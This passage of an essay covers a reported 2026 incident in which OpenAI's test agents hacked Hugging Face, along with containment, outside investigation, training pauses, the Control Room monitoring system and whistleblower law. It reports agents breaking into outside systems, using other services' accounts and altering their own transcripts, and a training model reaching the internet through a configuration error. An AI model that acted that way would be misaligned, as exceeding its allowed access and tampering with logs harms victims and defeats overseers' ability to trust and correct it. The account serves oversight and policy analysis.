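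OpenAI took longer to contain the models than to give notice. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models. It did not stop training and running the main model until 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version still in light use and shut that down too, so locating every copy took nine days. OpenAI (2026) also reported in late July that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was notifying the owners directly.

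Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which may matter in law. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that the offence is *knowingly* hacking a website, and that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear. If nobody at the company intended the break-in, prosecutors may have little basis for a criminal case, and a victim may have to sue the company for carelessness instead.

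#### Records and outside investigators

OpenAI kept the records and locked the model away instead of deleting it. But some agents had tampered with parts of their own transcripts. METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. Investigators of a similar incident should therefore compare an agent's transcript with logs from systems the agent could not reach.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. The researchers received over 1,000 unredacted transcripts and took no payment, though they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Because there was so much material, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

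OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. It is good that METR disclosed this, but an investigator who depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board uses experts from the airline and the manufacturer, but it writes the report itself and does not need the airline's permission to investigate.

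The outside report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of how OpenAI responded. It did correct OpenAI's first public account of 21 July, which described an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

#### Publication and correction

OpenAI published its full report 36 days after it first admitted its role. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding details, and OpenAI promised a report without giving a date. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

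In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Hutchins calls the July disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He has a point, because the disclosure dwells on how capable the models were and invites security teams to apply for access to them. The August report is harder to dismiss as advertising, because it lists the alerts OpenAI failed to act on. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to what the company had not disclosed, and OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

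The most important correction is that, under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, staff faced an unexplained danger and let the activity continue. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

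#### The restart

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before it began the largest one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it went ahead ten days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

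OpenAI did far more before this restart than it had before the one in July. But it never published what result would count as enough evidence, and no outsider confirmed that the training environment met the new requirements. It restarted two days after the reports came out, which left independent experts little time to find problems with the remedies.

### Medicare and Anthropic

OpenAI was slower to notify the Australian government about a different incident. It learned in August that its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Hugging Face already knew that somebody had attacked it, but a system owner who hasn't noticed an intrusion relies entirely on being told.

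On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so some of the victims may have waited months for an explanation. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models were running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions. OpenAI had also left out safeguards in its hacking test. Both companies had a reason to do this, since safeguards hide what a model can do, but a model with fewer safeguards needs stronger containment.

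One benchmark for how quickly to give notice is European data-protection law, which gives organisations 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to tell their regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That duty falls on whoever controls the data, not on a company whose software broke in from outside. California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but most of its definition requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the breach of Hugging Face caused none of these. A clause about models that deceive their developers might apply, but the developer is the first to decide whether it does.

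Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for old incidents, and that it has notified the owners of six Australian government sites. A company that searches this thoroughly will find more failures than a rival that doesn't, and so will look worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants all AI companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. A legal duty to log and investigate incidents this way would remove the advantage of not looking. Amodei has proposed that American law require companies to report serious incidents publicly.

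### What the pauses achieved

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in training got onto the internet again. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it used a configuration error to gain limited access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months.

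The first pause had therefore not fixed the barrier it was meant to strengthen, but it may have helped OpenAI notice the failure. In July, the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them. In September, a monitoring model caught the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Nobody can be sure that the monitoring made the difference, because there was only one incident before the pause and one after it, and the model being monitored in September may have been less persistent.

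The second pause led to a more basic change. The Insider reports that OpenAI disconnected the models from the internet, and it dates the restart to 1 October. The Jakarta Post carried the news on 24 October, so outsiders seem to have learned of the restart about three weeks late. By November OpenAI also had a central system, Control Room, that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of a decision. Each job needs the system's permission before the model produces output, and the models stop if Control Room breaks down. This should shorten searches for copies, like the one that took nine days in July, provided nobody can run a model outside the system. OpenAI says it checks for that constantly.

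OpenAI's decision on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from a model that had done badly in alignment tests. But it did not address the risks of internal use, and OpenAI had never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the July breach. The decision also did not delay the company's products for long. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced wider access to its Astra models, in a deal that also covered Sol 6.2.

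Anthropic chose to delay training without an incident forcing it to. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's 30 November announcement that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November to January. The company is moving well over 100 employees to safety and security work, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress on security is unsatisfactory in January, but he will decide whether it is.

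In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but this delay shows that it can stop alone for at least six weeks. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement to slow down. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down", he told Reuters (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). Neither company suffered obvious commercial damage from its short pause, which partly supports his view but doesn't show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

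Business Standard reported in late November, citing Axios, that some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt their companies can safely release certain unreleased models. Some questioned whether to keep training more capable models before better safety methods exist.

### When an employer does too little

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had believed on 27 June that the hacking test should stop. She could have raised this internally, refused to work on the test, gone to a regulator, spoken publicly or resigned. It usually makes sense to raise a concern internally first, because that requires the least sacrifice and can work fastest, but in an emergency she might have to skip that step.

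#### Raising it and refusing

A useful internal complaint identifies the run, the danger, the rule the run breaks and the action the researcher wants. It should ask for a decision by a certain time and go to somebody who can stop the run. The team that noticed the message board in May had the right information, but the people in charge of the July response did not grasp its importance. A dated message to them might have changed that, and would have left a record of who knew what.

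Managers who agree with a concern may still be too busy to act on it. David Robinson writes that he and his colleagues at OpenAI were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom considered big changes. If an employee hears that her concern is important but must wait, she should ask what would make it urgent.

A researcher who gets an unsatisfactory answer to her concerns can decline to take part in the work. The work may simply go to someone else, so refusing is more effective when colleagues join in. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Those employees objected to the work itself and had a clear demand. It is harder to formulate one when the complaint is that a company is generally too hasty.

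#### Regulators and the public

A regulator can demand documents and keep a source's name confidential. Going to a regulator is the better choice when the evidence is secret or when publishing it would help criminals. But the engineer needs to find an agency with authority over the problem, and the United States has no federal regulator for frontier models.

Researchers can voice concern publicly without leaking documents. In September the non-profit Palisade Research published video testimonials from current and former researchers. Neel Nanda, who works at DeepMind, called his own estimate of at least a 10% chance of human extinction "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described the laboratories as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". The public learns from such opinions that insiders are worried, but gets little that an outsider can check.

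Specific evidence is more useful and more dangerous to share. By early October OpenAI had reportedly parted ways with three safety researchers over an alleged leak of sensitive information. The public doesn't know what they allegedly shared, with whom or why, so it can't tell whether they were whistleblowers or had broken a reasonable rule. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that his warning to the board about poor security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the warning was the reason.

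Companies need to protect secrets, including the details of unpatched flaws. But when a laboratory dismisses safety staff for a leak, their colleagues may conclude that staying quiet is safer. An outside reviewer could examine such cases in confidence and report whether the employee had been trying to raise a danger.

#### Leaving or staying

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it or try to change it from inside. Managers listen more to people who might leave, but if those who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses the people most likely to complain. If all the worried researchers at a laboratory resign, it will have fewer arguments about safety and its work will probably be less safe.

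Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his Anthropic shares had vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk. His resignation drew attention to the issue, but he can do that only once, and he no longer sees the company's newest models. Robinson wondered whether he should have "stayed and fought", and concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside.

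There is a serious case for staying. In a 2025 essay, *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined a company too rushed to take proper care. He argued that even about ten concerned employees could get it to adopt some safeguards that required few resources. Holden Karnofsky has defended working at Anthropic on related grounds, arguing that a leading company can develop safeguards practical enough for its competitors to copy. He is a senior figure, so a junior researcher should not assume she would have the same influence.

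Staying also changes people. An employee makes friends with the colleagues she would have to criticise and acquires shares she would hate to lose. She may keep believing that she will speak up when it matters, while her idea of what matters keeps shifting. She can guard against this by writing down now what would make her leave and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

She can also check whether she has any influence. If she can name a test she got the company to run or a launch she delayed, and her likely replacement would not have done the same, she has a reason to stay. If a year has passed and she can name nothing, she can no longer cite her influence as a reason. She might still stay for the salary, which is an ordinary reason, but she shouldn't claim that she is staying for safety.

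### What whistleblower law protects

#### California

Most leading American laboratories are in California, where a law on frontier AI has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of that law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't need proof, only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and inform directors about reports every quarter.

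The protection is narrower than it sounds:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the network and spots a hole in it may not qualify, and neither may a contractor.
- A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face falls well below that, so an employee would have to argue that it was a sign of something much worse.
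- The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists are not on the list, and nor are the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

An older California law protects employees more broadly if they tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe to be a breach of any law. It would not help someone like Robinson, because a reckless culture is not in itself illegal.

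#### The European Union

The European Union's whistleblower directive is more generous in several ways. It protects contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If a company punishes someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go to the press if they first reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent or manifest danger.

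Since August 2026 this protection has extended to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office has an online channel for such reports. An employee must still point to a breach of the law. The directive also works through the courts of EU member states, so it may give a researcher in San Francisco little protection even if her company sells its models in Paris.

#### Federal law and proposals

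The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI, and until Congress passes one, staff have to fit their complaints to laws written for other purposes. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap. It would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay, and they could not waive these rights in an employment contract.

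Securities law is sometimes the best route for a complaint. It protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff came under those rules when its shares began trading in November 2026. A researcher who believes that the company misled investors about its safeguards can report that to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the rules don't cover a dangerous plan that the company described truthfully to investors.

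Contracts can also silence people before any law applies. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after journalists exposed it, and Altman apologised. Former staff then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged employees from reporting to the government.

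Even a good law mostly helps after the damage is done. A dismissed employee may win compensation years later, but in the meantime she has no salary, and other companies in a small industry may be wary of hiring her. Anyone thinking of reporting outside the company should see an independent lawyer before copying any files, because taking the wrong document can lose her a case she would otherwise win.
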